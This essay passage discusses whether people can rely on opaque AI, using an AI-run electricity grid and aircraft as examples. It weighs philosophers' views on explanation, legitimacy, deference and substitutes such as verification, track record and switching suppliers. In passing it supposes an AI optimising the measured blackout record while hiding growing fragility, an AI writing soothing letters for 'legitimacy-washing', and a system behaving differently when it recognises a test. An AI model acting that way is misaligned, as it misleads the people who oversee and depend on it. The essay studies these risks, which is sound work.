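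Scientists already rely on work they don't fully understand. Few physicists can derive the results that their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni argue that understanding is a matter of degree and that no individual has to understand everything. But in the ordinary division of labour, people can recover the understanding they lack. A shopkeeper who wants to know why carrying works in arithmetic can learn it from a schoolteacher in ten minutes. When only an AI system has ever worked something out, there may be no teacher or textbook. Lost comprehension then contributes to gradual disempowerment, because people who can't diagnose a system have to leave its correction to the system itself.

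People can often notice a fault without understanding the system. Grid operators can count blackouts and measure voltage, much as a driver can feel her brakes going soft without knowing how they work. But they will miss a decline in something they don't measure. For instance, an AI system could keep blackouts rare while making the grid more and more dependent on a few lines never failing at the same time. The blackout record would look excellent until those lines failed together, but an engineer who understood the system's plans would have a chance to notice the risk earlier.

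The comparison between the aircraft and the grid is weakest on repair. After the second MAX crash, US regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and passengers flew on other aircraft while Boeing fixed MCAS. Nobody can shut down a region's grid for that long. Ukraine's electricity companies recovered quickly from the 2015 attack because their staff could still work the switches by hand. If an AI-run grid failed in a region that had lost those skills, residents would have to wait for a repair that perhaps only another AI system could carry out. This problem would exist even if the AI were as reliable as an aircraft, because the region would have no substitute for the AI-run grid.

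### What do people with power owe to those under it?

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) starts from power rather than reliability. Lazar argues that those who govern others must use power for good ends, follow proper procedures and have the right to govern, and that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether these conditions are met. Suppose a town's computer secretly picks 100 residents to enforce the litter laws and keeps no record of its choice. The next day, one of these residents orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The resident can't show that he has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any.

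On this account, governments and companies that govern by algorithm owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, and only partly to the person a decision affects. They need to tell citizens which rules the system applied, what evidence it used, who authorised it and whether it treats similar cases alike, but they don't have to explain the mathematics. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme had a flaw that anyone could see from a simple explanation of its rule. The scheme checked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. A fruit picker who earned $26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, and could receive a bill for money she didn't owe.

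Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, makes a parallel case based on individuals' interests. People can't avoid institutions such as courts, employers and lenders, so they need to be able to influence the rules, plan around them and challenge mistakes, which Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. After Washington, D.C. began to use a secret formula to identify ineffective teachers, some teachers lost their jobs and couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Kyle Behm, a job applicant, learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family to do this for them. Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to state their general rules and the reasons for them, with free experts to help people who need it.

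Flying involves little power of this kind. Passengers choose to board, and the aircraft takes them all to the same place. Lazar gives three reasons why patients can accept a treatment that nobody can explain: trials have shown that it works, patients trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. All three apply fairly well to flying.

They apply to only part of what a grid does. Everybody wants a steady voltage, so the grid resembles the aircraft in that respect. But when there isn't enough power for everyone, someone has to go without. If AI chooses between a hospital, a factory and a poor suburb, it is governing people whose interests conflict and who can't realistically live without electricity. A resident whose street has lost power three times this winter has a fair claim to know why. The EU's new right to an explanation may not help her, because it exempts AI used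 as a safety component in the electricity supply.

No one would need to understand the AI's internal workings to meet her claim. The grid's owner could publish a rule, such as sparing hospitals and cutting power to the other districts in turn, and residents could compare it with the record of cuts. If the AI decides each cut separately by weighing hundreds of factors, there is no rule to publish, and she is in the same position as Ana with her personal speed limit.

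Some philosophers doubt that explanations are the right thing to demand. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to get out of automated systems, and suggests judging the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, consider a general right to explanation often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The resident could learn from outcomes that her suburb loses power twice as often as others, but not whether there was a good reason, such as a hospital on every other circuit. She could use the outcomes to make a complaint, but somebody would still have to answer it.

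Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, warns that people may resist a system they don't see as legitimate, even if it performs well. Social media companies gave far more people a chance to speak, but still faced a backlash over their right to set the rules. Where explaining each decision isn't feasible, Abiri suggests published principles, short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and a reliable way to have decisions reviewed.

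But Abiri defines legitimacy by what people believe, which makes it easier to achieve than legitimacy as Lazar defines it. Abiri cites survey research from China in which orderly legal procedure by itself made people more accepting of government policies, even online censorship. An AI system that wrote soothing letters might win the same acceptance without giving anyone a reason they could assess. Abiri calls this danger "legitimacy-washing".

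### Understanding as an end in itself

Heidari and Mohseni also hold that understanding is valuable in its own right. Lazar illustrates this by comparing two people who make the same choices. One makes every decision by horoscope and, by luck, does very well, while the other has good reasons that she understands. Lazar thinks the second person is more in charge of her life, and that a community is likewise less in charge of its affairs if it relies on decisions it can't understand.

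Someone who accepts this can still use results that nobody understands. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and few patients would have preferred to wait. Heidari and Mohseni would likewise let people use an AI-discovered treatment once trials had shown that it worked. They would record it as verified but not yet understood, and prioritise research that might explain it. They admit that money spent explaining a treatment that already works can't go towards finding the next one. Understanding is therefore worth funding, as music and archaeology are, but its value is a poor reason to ban useful results.

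### What can stand in for understanding?

A middle position is that people can safely rely on an opaque system if they can verify or replace it, or if it has a good record. Each of these substitutes for understanding works only under certain conditions.

| Substitute | What it needs | How well it would suit an AI-run grid |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A stated requirement that covers what people care about, and a check that doesn't depend on the system itself | Well for "never overload this line", badly for "share the cuts fairly" until people agree on what is fair |
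| Track record | Many similar cases, a way to recognise failures, and a system that stays the same | Well for daily balancing, badly for rare collapses |
| Switching suppliers | A rival with different faults, a way to compare the two, and a means of keeping the service running during the change | Badly, unless the region keeps staff or a second system ready to take over |

A track record is much better evidence for aircraft than for grids, because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year and a region has only one grid. If the grid runs for ten years without a collapse, we can be 95 per cent confident only that collapses happen less often than about once every three years. Simulations can supply more cases, but only of events that somebody thought to simulate.

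When an AI system has a good track record, human judgement can seem to add nothing. Suppose an AI system answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no medical questions correctly, a doctor answers 80 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of every 100 questions, they will disagree on about 23, and the AI will be right on about 19 of those. A doctor who always prefers her own answer will therefore usually be wrong when they disagree. Some philosophers conclude that she should replace her own reasons with the verdict of the more reliable party.

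Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that goes too far, partly because a system that is nearly always right will come to seem infallible. Lange thinks the doctor should normally defer to the system, except when the question lies outside the area in which people have tested it, it shows bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable source disagrees, or she has evidence that it probably didn't consider. These exceptions are sensible, but she needs some understanding to apply them. For example, she can't suspect that the system has overlooked a patient's unusual medical history unless she knows why that history matters.

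*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about soldiers. It treats judgement as a limited resource, rather as Whitehead treated thought. A commander may hand some tasks to an opaque system if she would otherwise be too overloaded to judge well and has no transparent alternative. She can learn its habits as a handler learns an animal's, but she shouldn't use it without at least a minimal understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make. The comparison with animals is limited because developers may replace a model within months, whereas a handler can keep working with the same animal.

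Switching suppliers requires the least knowledge, because a customer can leave a bad supplier without knowing why it failed. Hayek's manufacturers can likewise turn to substitutes when tin becomes expensive. But if every rival company has built its product on the same AI model, the customer will find the same fault wherever she goes. Lazar similarly argues that a user's consent to a digital platform counts for little unless she has a reasonable alternative.

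All three substitutes still depend on people who understand the grid, even if nobody understands the AI. Somebody has to write the requirement, recognise a near miss and keep the power on while a new supplier takes over. A region that kept its electrical engineers could probably rely on an opaque system with some confidence. Letting them go because the system had worked well would be much riskier.

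### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides agree that no one has to understand everything, and both Hardwig and his critics would board an aircraft they didn't fully understand.

The two sides disagree about what kind of thing an AI system is. People who see it as an instrument think that testing it is enough, while people who see it as more like an expert also want to know whose interests it serves. This is partly a question of fact, because the instrument view is harder to hold if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. The two sides also disagree about whether people could recover the understanding they give up. Whitehead's view is reassuring as long as somebody can still think the operation through when it goes wrong.

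The disagreement about power is different because better evidence about AI wouldn't settle it. Lazar writes that people would have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, simply because he is a dictator. Someone who would rather keep the dictator will also be content with an AI-run electricity grid that allocates blackouts well but without explanation.
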